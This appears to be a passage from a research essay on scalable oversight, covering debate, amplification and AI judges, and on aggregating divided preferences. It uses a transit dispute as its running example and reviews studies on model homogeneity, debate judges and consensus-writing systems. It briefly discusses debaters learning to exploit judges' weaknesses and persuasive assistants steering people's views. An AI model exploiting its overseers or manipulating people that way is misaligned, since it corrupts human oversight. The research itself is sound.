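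The experiment tested grammar, not values, and used fairly small, old models. A verb form can also be rare because it is difficult, whereas the night workers' answer is as easy to write as the commuters'. Still, the pattern is consistent with the models above, in which the smallest groups lose representation first.

Other research measures how much finished models' answers vary. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models 100 open-ended questions based on real chatbot conversations, repeating each question 50 times per model. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was nearly as high, at 0.71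 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a "hivemind" and worry about its long-term effect on human thought. If they are right, a developer who consults several models to get a range of views would get less variety than expected. They don't establish the cause, but the possible causes they mention include shared data and training on text from other models.

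Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the original comparison exaggerates the similarity between answers. Answers to unrelated questions have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be much closer. Even among answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original research, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but a high score often means only that two answers share a topic and a style.

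In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers formed two visible groups, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 answers from the paper's data, covering 43 models. The river appeared in 90 per cent of the answers and weaving in only 3 per cent, alongside many other rare images. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody had measured how often they would do so when given the same prompt. If 90 per cent of people would choose a river, the models are copying people accurately. The transit example is easier to judge because the residents' split is known.

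The rare images also give some reason for optimism. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers couldn't be classified. A similar instruction might make the Answerer recommend the night bus more often if it still does so occasionally, but is unlikely to help once repeated training has removed the bus from its answers altogether.

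Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people assessing each item, and compared them with the scores of 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The models' scores matched average human ratings less well on the items that divided people most. Part of this drop is probably statistical, since split ratings produce averages near the middle of the scale that are hard to predict. The result is still a reason for caution about replacing a human panel with a model, because minorities most need the model to be accurate on disputed questions.

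None of these experiments tests amplification. Jiang and colleagues measured finished models, Xiao and colleagues tested one round of reward training, and Guo and colleagues trained models on text the models had generated, without splitting questions or combining answers. The amplification experiments of 2018 repeated the training, but on puzzles with a correct answer. A direct test would start with a panel whose split of opinion is known, run ten rounds of amplification on a disputed question, and measure the split after each round. The test could be small and could compare several of the procedures described here.

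### Fresh answers from people

One safeguard is to ask people again in every round, though how well this works depends on where their answers enter the process. Suppose the developers keep the majority-of-three procedure but take a fixed fraction of each round's training data directly from residents, who still divide 60 to 40, and the rest from the previous version's filtered answers. The share of answers favoring the night bus then stabilizes instead of falling to zero.

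| Fresh answers in the training data | Night bus in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 32% |
| All | 40% |

Even 10 per cent fresh data keeps the minority's answer, the bus, from disappearing completely, which matters because a lost answer can't return. But half of the data has to be fresh before the bus gets close to its true level of support.

Developers might instead put a resident on each panel of three, alongside two answers from the model, so that people have a third of the votes in every decision. This delays the loss of the minority preference but does not prevent it. If a share p of the model's answers recommends fares, the panel chooses fares with probability p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6, which is larger than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. The share for the bus falls from 40 per cent to 7 per cent after ten rounds and keeps falling towards zero.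 As the two model answers agree more often, they outvote the resident more often, and when they do, her vote for the bus does not reach the training data.

Keeping the original answers is cheaper than collecting new ones. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that models avoid collapse when developers add new data to the old data instead of replacing it. For the transit question, this would preserve residents' original views but wouldn't capture later changes, such as commuters coming to value the night bus after a hospital moves its shift times.

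Fresh answers help only if they are independent of the model. A resident who has just spent 15 minutes with a persuasive assistant may repeat its view, and the developers would then train on the model's opinion as if it were a human one. The answers may not even come from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human metaphors to compare with the models' metaphors, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use them as a baseline.

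## What experiments with disagreeing judges have found

If people are to supply fresh judgements in every round of training, the oversight procedure's effect on those judgements matters. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose that debate improves a judge's verdicts above some threshold of ability and worsens them below it. Testing for this threshold is one way to study the effect. Researchers have since held debates before human and AI judges with opposing beliefs. Most of this work measures whether judges reach the truth, which is easier to score than whether the result respects what they want.

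### The threshold hypothesis

Irving and Askell call the threshold model an intuition and describe ways it could fail. The region between good and bad judges could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many.

They also say that a test would need experimenters who know the right answer, a plausible wrong answer, debaters who know more than the judge, and a judge who can check a few facts. The debaters must also be good at lying. If they aren't, honesty may look like the winning strategy only because nobody has practised lying.

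Their informal trials show how easily a test can mislead. In one game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, and the judge could check only a single pixel from each of them. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also expose a human liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which an AI system might find easy even when lying. In another trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. When the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout a later debate, every judge who read the transcript identified the honest side. The threshold may depend on the format of the debate as well as on the judge.

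### Judges who start from a false belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, using human judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about it. Some judges saw two AI systems argue opposite sides, while others used consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge. Debate beat consultancy by 10 per cent overall. Accuracy improved by 15.2 per cent for mainstream judges and by 4.7 per cent for sceptical judges who had initially misjudged the claims.

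Debate made the sceptics somewhat better judges, whereas it should have made them worse if they were below the threshold. The better-informed group gained about three times as much. These results fit the hypothesis if both groups were above the threshold, so the hypothesis is hard to refute unless someone specifies the threshold in advance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, found the opposite pattern. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The government banned such flights, but someone who thinks engineers never built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably believe that it only funded research. The researchers asked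 507 people for their general beliefs and kept the numbers with true and false beliefs roughly equal. In the main condition, each participant picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a statement that could be true or false, and the participant could question that copy.

| Starting belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
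|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised the accuracy of judges with false beliefs by 24 points, though they were still wrong more often than right. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, but it raised judges' average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

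The overall gain from debate is statistically significant, but neither belief group's gain is significant on its own. The main condition was also small, with only 92 judges. They gave 53 right answers after the debate, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least that many right about one time in eleven. Two other groups read debates in the same way before a discussion. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent after the debate, which is better evidence that debate helps.

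The two studies may have different findings about who benefits because their topics differ. Far more people are attached to what they believed during the pandemic than to a view on whether chemists can make mirror-image molecules. A dispute over a night bus is probably closer to the pandemic case.

More accurate judges don't necessarily disagree less. If all the questions in Carro and colleagues' main condition were equally hard, two randomly chosen judges would have given different answers 48 per cent of the time before the debate and 49 per cent after it. A judge who started with a true belief and one who started with a false belief would have differed 57 per cent of the time before and 52 per cent after. So some of the disagreement between the belief groups seems to have come from errors that the debate corrected, but most of it remained, even though the question was factual and nobody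 had anything to lose. People with different interests may still disagree after their factual mistakes are corrected.

### The threshold in AI judges

The same researchers ran debates before AI judges whose instructions assigned them a true or a false belief. One of these judges, GPT-5.2, behaved much as the threshold hypothesis predicts. After the debate, its accuracy rose from 86.4 to 99.5 per cent when its assigned belief was true and fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent when it was false. The model was equally capable in both cases, so ability alone can't determine which side of the threshold a judge is on.

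Other models behaved differently. When assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent accuracy. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Small open models' answers also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second.

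An assigned belief is an imperfect substitute for a real one. Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to respond from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about AI judges. Judges with human-like personas reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without personas. But a panel that stands in for a city's residents also has to disagree where the residents do, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

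The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments were ordinary models instructed to persuade, and they hadn't trained against these judges. Irving and Askell worry about debaters that have learned a judge's weaknesses over many rounds, so a judge who does well against an untrained debater could still do badly against a trained one.

### Voting and talking

Irving and Askell ask whether teams judge better than individuals, and whether a team should vote or discuss the question. Carro and colleagues tested both methods with people. In the discussion condition, 127 participants read a debate, answered individually and then joined an online chat of two to four participants. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Participants then answered again, but they didn't have to agree.

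The debate raised their accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, although this gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2 per cent, with seven people switching to the wrong answer and six to the right one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. When one person instead talked with two AI judges, one for each statement, human accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance.

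After the experiment, the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before reading the debate and 62.5 per cent after. Giving confident judges more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65.3 per cent, a difference of two groups.

These gains are larger than the gain in the discussion condition, but that doesn't establish that people should vote instead of talking. The voting figures are based on one decision per group, while the discussion figures are based on a score for each person. The voting groups also started lower, so they had more room to improve.

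Who sat on the panel mattered more than how the votes were weighted. After the debate, the majority was right in 83.3 per cent of groups where most members had started with a true general belief, and in 41.7 per cent of groups where most had started with a false one. A city that draws three judges at random for each question could get very different verdicts depending on which judges it drew, even on a question of fact and after a good debate.

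Weighting judges' answers by confidence also makes less sense for values than for facts. Among people who had read a debate, answers with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for all answers. That is a reasonable case for trusting confident judges on factual questions, but it gives no reason to trust a confident commuter on how much the night bus is worth to somebody else. The AI judges with false beliefs, however, were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

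The larger panels in this study had three or seven judges, all of them AI models. Judges with one assigned belief outnumbered the others by one. Some panels used copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models and gave each judge a persona, such as a Christian who always votes Republican. The table shows accuracy before and after the judges discussed the debate. The scores are for the joint decision in the panel that had to agree, and for individual judges in the other panels.

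| Panel of AI judges | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, must agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, may differ | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, may differ | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges, may differ | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, may differ | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Of these changes, only the loss when three copies had to agree and the gain in mixed panels of seven are significant after correction. When copies voted independently, panels of three scored 53.8 per cent and panels of seven scored 56.3 per cent, neither significantly better than the same panel's vote before the debate. Larger panels of copies may not help much because copies tend to make the same mistakes, while the jury theorem assumes that judges' mistakes are independent.

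Diversity looks useful here, but the mixed panels differed from the others in both models and personas, so it isn't clear which helped. Discussion made the mixed panels more accurate, but no one tested voting in them, and a simple vote might have worked as well.

Discussion among copies mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25.1 per cent of the time when panels could stay divided and 53.8 per cent of the time when they had to agree. Judges in the majority changed theirs 8.2 and 5.1 per cent of the time, respectively. In panels of seven copies, dissenters abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, 16.5 per cent of the time compared with 8.6 per cent. In mixed panels of seven, they abandoned right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 per cent.

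On a question of fact, an experimenter can look up the answer and see that the panel got it wrong. If a panel of three residents had to agree about the night bus and its only night worker gave in, there would be no answer to look up. The record would show that all three agreed after talking, and the city would report no dispute. About 10 per cent of the people in the online chats changed their answers, but nobody asked them to agree, so the results don't show how often a lone night worker would give in under pressure to agree.

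### When the lone dissenter is right

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured how often a dissenter in an AI debate has the right answer. They asked three models from different companies 1,754 questions from six standard tests. The tests cover school science, arithmetic, common sense and similar subjects, and every question has an official answer. Each model answered alone, then read the others' reasoning and argued for two rounds.

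The models split two to one on 686 questions, or 39.1 per cent of the total. The dissenter was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 per cent. That rate ranged from 14.0 per cent on pronoun-reference puzzles to 47.0 per cent on one set of common-sense questions. Across all questions, majority voting was right 74.3 per cent of the time. Siding with the dissenter whenever the dissenter was right would have raised that to 84.3 per cent.

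Real referees did much worse. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided when to overrule the majority, it corrected 70 mistakes and introduced 94 new ones. He et al. instead trained a small statistical model on features of the debate, such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning and who changed position. It overruled 48 majorities and was right about 39 of them, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. They acknowledge that they tuned the model separately on each test, sometimes with very few examples, so part of that gain may be luck.

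For oversight, the 25.5 per cent figure is a good reason to examine a dissenter's argument before outvoting it, at least when the question has a correct answer. The remedy is harder to apply to disputes over values, such as the one about night buses, because the statistical model learned from cases in which someone already knew that the minority was right, and these disputes have no such record. The standard tests also contained some disputes of this kind. Three of the model's nine mistakes were on questions with more than one reasonable reading, where the official answer happened to match the majority's.

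A dissenter may also be wrong about every fact and still have needs the city should consider. For example, a night worker might overestimate ridership and lose the argument about cost, but still have no other way to get home.

### Whether AI judges stay neutral

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models acknowledge that people disagree. The researchers collected about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers, from ten datasets. Examples include whether doctors should carry out a procedure that would paralyse one patient but save four others from paralysis, whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and whether biting your nails in public is rude. Where a dataset recorded how people had answered, the researchers generally excluded questions on which more than 70 per cent had agreed.

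The study tested five models in three roles. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it read a short case for each side and either picked the better one (ties were allowed) or scored each from 0 to 10. In a debate, two copies of the model argued for three rounds and a third copy decided the result.

The models were fairly neutral when answering questions but much more likely to take a side as judges or in debates. Debate judges also tended to keep their initial position regardless of who was debating. So a developer who checks that a chatbot gives balanced answers can't assume it will judge in a balanced way.

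A judge may pick a winner because its case was better written, not because the judge agrees with it. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave weight to reasoning and presentation. But training uses only the verdict, not the reasons behind it. If a model judge keeps choosing the case for cheaper fares because that case is easier to write well, the agents will learn to recommend cheaper fares.

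Letting judges declare a tie doesn't solve the problem, since these judges could already do so. Having a neutral option does seem to matter for answerers, since in early tests GPT-4o usually picked a side unless it was told it could be neutral. A city that wants its system to report disputes would have to explicitly instruct it to do so, and then check the judging separately from the answers.

The questions also mix uncertainty about facts with disagreement over preferences. Nobody knows whether parallel universes exist, but people who disagree about live music know what they like. A model could admit ignorance about the universe and still miss a conflict between residents. All the judges in this experiment were AI models, so the results don't show whether a human panel would stay neutral, and newer models may behave differently.

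### The missing experiment

None of these four studies asked people on the losing side whether the procedure had taken their interests into account. All four used debate, and none tested amplification or recursive critique, in which AI systems criticise each other's criticisms until a person can judge them. An earlier debate study by some members of Carro's team used subjective questions and found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, but it didn't measure respect either.

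A test of respect needs a substitute for the known answer, and Irving and Askell suggest a partial one in their proposal for debates about job applicants. Nobody knows which applicant an employer should call back, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the applicant's name. Similarly, experimenters can check whether minority interests still count after they draw a new set of judges or split the question differently, even if they don't know whether the city should run the night bus.

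Measuring whether a minority's strongest interests count is harder, but real money could help. Suppose groups of ten participants choose between two plans. Plan A pays eight members £2 each. Plan B pays the other two £3 each in half of the groups and £30 each in the rest. Selfish participants would split eight to two in every group, so a majority vote would always choose plan A. But plan A pays £16 in total, while plan B pays £6 in half of the groups and £60 in the rest. If a procedure chooses plan B more often when it pays £30 each, the strength of the minority's interest is influencing the result. Experimenters can measure this influence without deciding how much is right.

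They could compare several procedures:

- a majority vote without any discussion;
- a debate before one participant, drawn at random;
- a debate before a panel of participants, who then vote;
- amplification, with different participants answering different subquestions.

The experimenters could add a third plan that pays everyone less than plan A, to test whether a procedure ever chooses a plan that everyone rejects. To test whether the procedure reports disputes, they could show outsiders only the final recommendation and ask them to guess how the group had divided. If the outsiders guess that everyone agreed, the recommendation did not reveal the dispute.

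The experimenters should also ask minority members whether they had a fair hearing, just as researchers testing AI-written consensus statements ask participants whether they endorse the result. Ideally, they would ask once before announcing the decision and once after, since people who have just lost £30 may judge the hearing harshly.

Ordinary samples would be too small to test whether minority members find debate fairer than a plain vote. If 30 per cent of them call a plain vote fair, researchers would need about 160 minority members per procedure for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent under debate. They would need more if members of the same group influence one another. With two minority members in every group of ten, that means 800 participants per procedure. If the minority were wheelchair users and the sample matched a city where they make up two per cent of riders,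 it would take 8,000 per procedure. A sample the size of Carro and colleagues' would include only about ten wheelchair users, so researchers would have to recruit minorities deliberately.

Money also represents only some of what people care about. Losing £30 in an experiment is different from being unable to get into a station, so a later study would have to involve residents and a decision that affects them.

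If minority members reported a clear rise in satisfaction, the procedure might have served their interests better, or a persuasive AI system might have talked them into wanting less. Comparing their answers with what they were paid would help separate these explanations, as would asking them again several months later, when the effect of persuasion has had time to fade.

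## What an explicit rule adds and what it costs

A city that can't wait for those experiments could amplify each resident or group separately and then combine their conclusions by a published rule, keeping that rule separate from the oversight procedure. Researchers have tried explicit rules on groups of people who disagree, though not together with amplification, and economists have known about some of the drawbacks for decades.

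### Proxies that vote

One proposal gives each person an AI proxy and lets the proxies vote until the result settles. It has four steps.

1. A reward model learns what a person wants from two sources, what she does and what she approves of. People tend to discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, for example. If her underlying preferences are the same in both, the differences point to biases. Designers still have to label some examples of bias, because behaviour alone can't show which parts of it are mistakes.
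2. The designers train a proxy agent on each reward model. Amplification belongs here, since a proxy with assistants could work out what each transit plan would mean for its resident.
3. The proxies vote, see the result and vote again. Through reinforcement learning they discover which votes get the best outcome for the people they represent.
4. The voting stops when one option wins unambiguously.

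The proposal assumes that voters will vote tactically, and its success depends on repeated tactical voting leading to a stable result. A proof of concept with very simple learning agents behaved sensibly, but a system with a city's worth of amplified proxies would be far more complex.

A stable result can also depend on what look like engineering details. For example, three proxies might each cast all of their group's votes as a block, with the option that gets the most votes winning.

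| Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Lower fares | Night bus | Lifts |
| 35 | Night bus | Lifts | Lower fares |
| 25 | Lifts | Night bus | Lower fares |

If all three proxies vote for their first choice, lower fares win with 40 votes. The lifts proxy can improve on this by switching to the night bus, which then wins by 60 to 40, and after that no proxy can do better by changing its vote. But if the night-bus proxy moves first, it switches to lifts, which win by 60 to 40, and that result is just as stable. Whoever programs the order of moves therefore chooses between the bus and the lifts, so a city that wants an explicit rule would have to publish the order too.

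Proxies save people time. *Habermolt* (2026), which presents a system for delegating deliberation to AI representatives, points out that existing AI mediators still need people to read, write and return as a discussion develops. However, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) warns that opinions in simulated democracies tend to drift towards baseline perspectives during deliberation. If that happened to the night workers' proxies, the city would get the wrong answer even though it counted the votes correctly.

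### Consensus statements

DeepMind researchers have tested explicit rules on the smaller task of writing a statement that a divided group can endorse. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 groups, to train and test their system. Members of each group wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each statement, based on the opinion that member had written.

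A social welfare function, a formula that turns the members' scores into one score for the group, chose the winner. For n members with scores u₁ to uₙ, the formula is W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)), where α measures aversion to inequality. With α = 0 it gives the average. At α = 1 the geometric mean takes its place, which ranks statements by the product of the scores, and as α grows without limit only the lowest score counts. These choices can favour different statements:

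| Members' scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 2 | 5.75 | 5.12 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Groups preferred the system's statements to those of models that had only received a prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. On 40.8 per cent of the questions that had divided a group, at least one of its statements won some agreement from every member. When the researchers silently left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the resulting statements less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. So the statements reflected what members had written.

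However, the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating, and Bakker and colleagues say they can't conclude that different functions lead to different behaviour. A likely reason is that one model wrote all 16 candidates with the same aim, so they may have been too similar for the choice of function to matter, and an explicit rule can't protect a minority if none of the candidates does.

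### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, replaced the scores with rankings and added a round of criticism. For each question, about five people privately wrote their opinions. The system, called the Habermas Machine, generated candidate statements, predicted how each member would rank them and held a simulated election. Its voting rule was independent of clones, so near-identical statements couldn't split the vote. Members ranked the top candidates, criticised the winner and then ranked revised statements.

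In 75 groups, an extra participant acted as a human mediator. These mediators were trained and promised a bonus for winning statements, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute the high endorsement mostly to the simulated election. That is some evidence for predicting and counting each member's ranking, though not for one voting rule over another.

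To measure minority influence, the researchers converted opinions and statements into numbers and placed them on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. Criticism raised that weight to 0.36 in the revised statements.

People's own views mostly moved the other way, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. In one set of groups, the share that ended up unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Reading other members' opinions alone produced no such convergence. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements that leaned that way, which is evidence against the simplest kind of persuasion by the machine. A weight of 0.36 doesn't show whether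 the minority's strongest interests counted, since the measure records only where an opinion lies between agreement and disagreement.

Critics have mostly attacked the goal. According to *The Deliberative Deficit*, high rankings can't distinguish people who have taken in one another's perspectives from people who have found a wording they can accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had responded to a similar worry by saying that a statement need not express a single view and can describe a settled disagreement. A statement such as "we all want safe streets, but we disagree about the night bus" would pass the third test of respect. But it would first have to win the election, and a vaguer statement about better transport for everyone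 might well get more votes.

### From five people to a thousand

A random group of five has less than a 10 per cent chance of including anyone from a 2 per cent minority, so small groups usually miss the views of minorities such as wheelchair users. Larger groups make oversight harder, because no one can easily check whether a statement faithfully reflects 1,000 opinions. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues proposed addressing this with scalable oversight, using AI critics to find flaws in a statement and breaking the work into smaller tasks that people can check.

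In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents can inspect the statements at every level. The seating can determine which concerns survive. Suppose a table's statement includes a concern only if at least three people raise it. If 20 wheelchair users are seated at random, there is about a 7 per cent chance that any of the 100 tables has three of them, so their concern will probably disappear at the first level. If they are seated together at two tables, it will reach the second level.

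Summarising all the opinions at once has its own bias, against minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their own opinion was a minority one. Every model tested represented these self-described minority opinions less well than the rest, though the study covered only two questions. A fair voting rule later in the process can't restore an opinion that the summary has dropped.

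### Public input to AI companies

AI companies have also asked the public how their systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. The organisers favoured principles supported across groups that voted differently, so a principle that one group loved and another disliked did badly. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries with the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the changes this suggested and declined others.

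The Habermas Machine's trials included a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

Each of these exercises had a method for combining opinions, but the company still decided what to do with the result. That decision is also part of the aggregation rule, so publishing only the method for combining opinions discloses only part of the rule.

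### Reasons to misreport

People who know a rule can exploit it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule accepts any set of rankings and picks one winner, and at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her ranking.

Among the hundred transit judges, for example, the Borda count picks the night bus over lower fares by 145 points to 110. But if 36 of the 55 commuters pretend to prefer the bus with the worse timetable to the better one, a comparison nobody had reason to think was controversial, the night bus falls to 109 points and lower fares win.

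When a rule measures how strongly people feel about an option, participants may gain influence by overstating how much they like or dislike it. The 2026 follow-up by Tessler and colleagues gives this as a drawback of the welfare functions in the earlier system. Rankings limit the exaggeration but don't remove it. In the Habermas Machine, criticism raised the minority's weight, so a member of the majority who knew this might criticise a statement he liked.

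Drawing one judge at random and following her ranking avoids the problem, because her answer matters only when it decides the outcome. But one eccentric judge sometimes overrules a large majority, which few cities would accept for a decision as large as a tram line.

### What comparisons lose

Even honest comparisons leave out information. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much benefit people can lose as a result. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the benefit that was possible.

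In their model, each person values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), the same curve that reward models use. The number β measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. A low β helps the trainer because people then choose inconsistently when they care little about the difference between two options and consistently when they care a lot.

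For example, 55 commuters each value lower fares at 0.1 and the night bus at 0, while 45 night workers value the bus at 0.9 and fares at 0. With β = 5, the commuters often pick the bus by chance, while the workers almost never pick fares, so the bus wins 65 per cent of comparisons. With β = 50, nearly everyone picks their favourite and the bus wins only 45 per cent. A method that followed the majority would then choose lower fares, with an average benefit of 0.055, about a seventh of the 0.405 from the bus.

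If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). For β = 5, this bound is about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in direct comparisons. The table gives their results for large β, with and without a limit on how far training can move the model from its reference version.

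| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, sometimes unbounded |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |

So a better rule can avoid much of the loss, but not all of it. For the 23 voters whose majorities formed a cycle, NLHF also gives the same mixture that two debaters would settle on if randomly drawn judges decided the debate. If judges vote for the answer they prefer, this debate set-up may therefore have the best available guarantee for average benefit, even though nobody designed it as a voting rule. This follows from the mathematics, but nobody seems to have tested it.

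The same mathematics suggests that amplification could make judges' choices reveal less about how much they care. If it helps them see clearly which plan suits them, they will choose that plan more reliably, which raises β. A city might then have to ask them directly how strongly they feel, which brings back the problem of exaggeration.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reduces the loss by giving different groups different answers. The method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns from one comparison per person. It guarantees each group the same worst-case distortion that NLHF guarantees the whole population. In a test that simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 with NLHF.

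Small groups still require large samples. Under the formula from Brodkey and colleagues, a group with 2 per cent of users needs a sample 50 times as large as the whole population would need for the same accuracy. The method also suits coffee and chatbots, which can differ between users, better than trams, since a city can't build lifts at a station for some riders and leave them out for others.

### Weights that shift

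Many explicit rules give each person a fixed weight. This works less well when people disagree about facts as well as values. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed that when an AI system serves several people with different beliefs, everyone may prefer, in advance, a policy whose weights change as evidence comes in.

Suppose the city tries the night bus for a year, then chooses permanently between the bus and lower fares. Commuters think there is an 80 per cent chance that few people will ride it, while night workers think there is an 80 per cent chance that many will. With equal fixed weights, the city might toss a coin, giving each side a 50 per cent chance of winning. But the two sides could agree to keep the bus if many people ride it and cut fares otherwise. Each side would then think it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, so both would prefer this agreement to the coin toss, even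 if ridership had no effect on how much either side wanted its plan.

In general, suppose the two sides start with weights w₁ and w₂, and gave the evidence h probabilities P₁(h) and P₂(h) before seeing it. After h, the policy acts as if the weights were w₁P₁(h) and w₂P₂(h). If many people ride the bus, the night workers' weight is four times the commuters'. If both sides had made the same forecast, the ratio of the weights wouldn't have changed. The weights can stay fixed in Harsanyi's theorem because it assumes everyone uses the same probabilities.

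This is awkward for minorities. A night worker who was too optimistic about ridership loses influence over the service that takes her home, though she needs it as much as before. The losing side will also want to renegotiate, so the agreement works only if the system enforces it. Writing fixed weights into a rule would prevent these shifts in influence, but it would also give up an arrangement that everyone would have chosen beforehand.

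Amplification could help here by settling as many factual questions as possible before people agree on weights. If both sides read the same ridership study and reach the same forecast, neither has a reason to bet against the other. If their forecasts still differ, the city could set a minimum weight for each group and accept that the result will look inefficient to people who are confident of winning.

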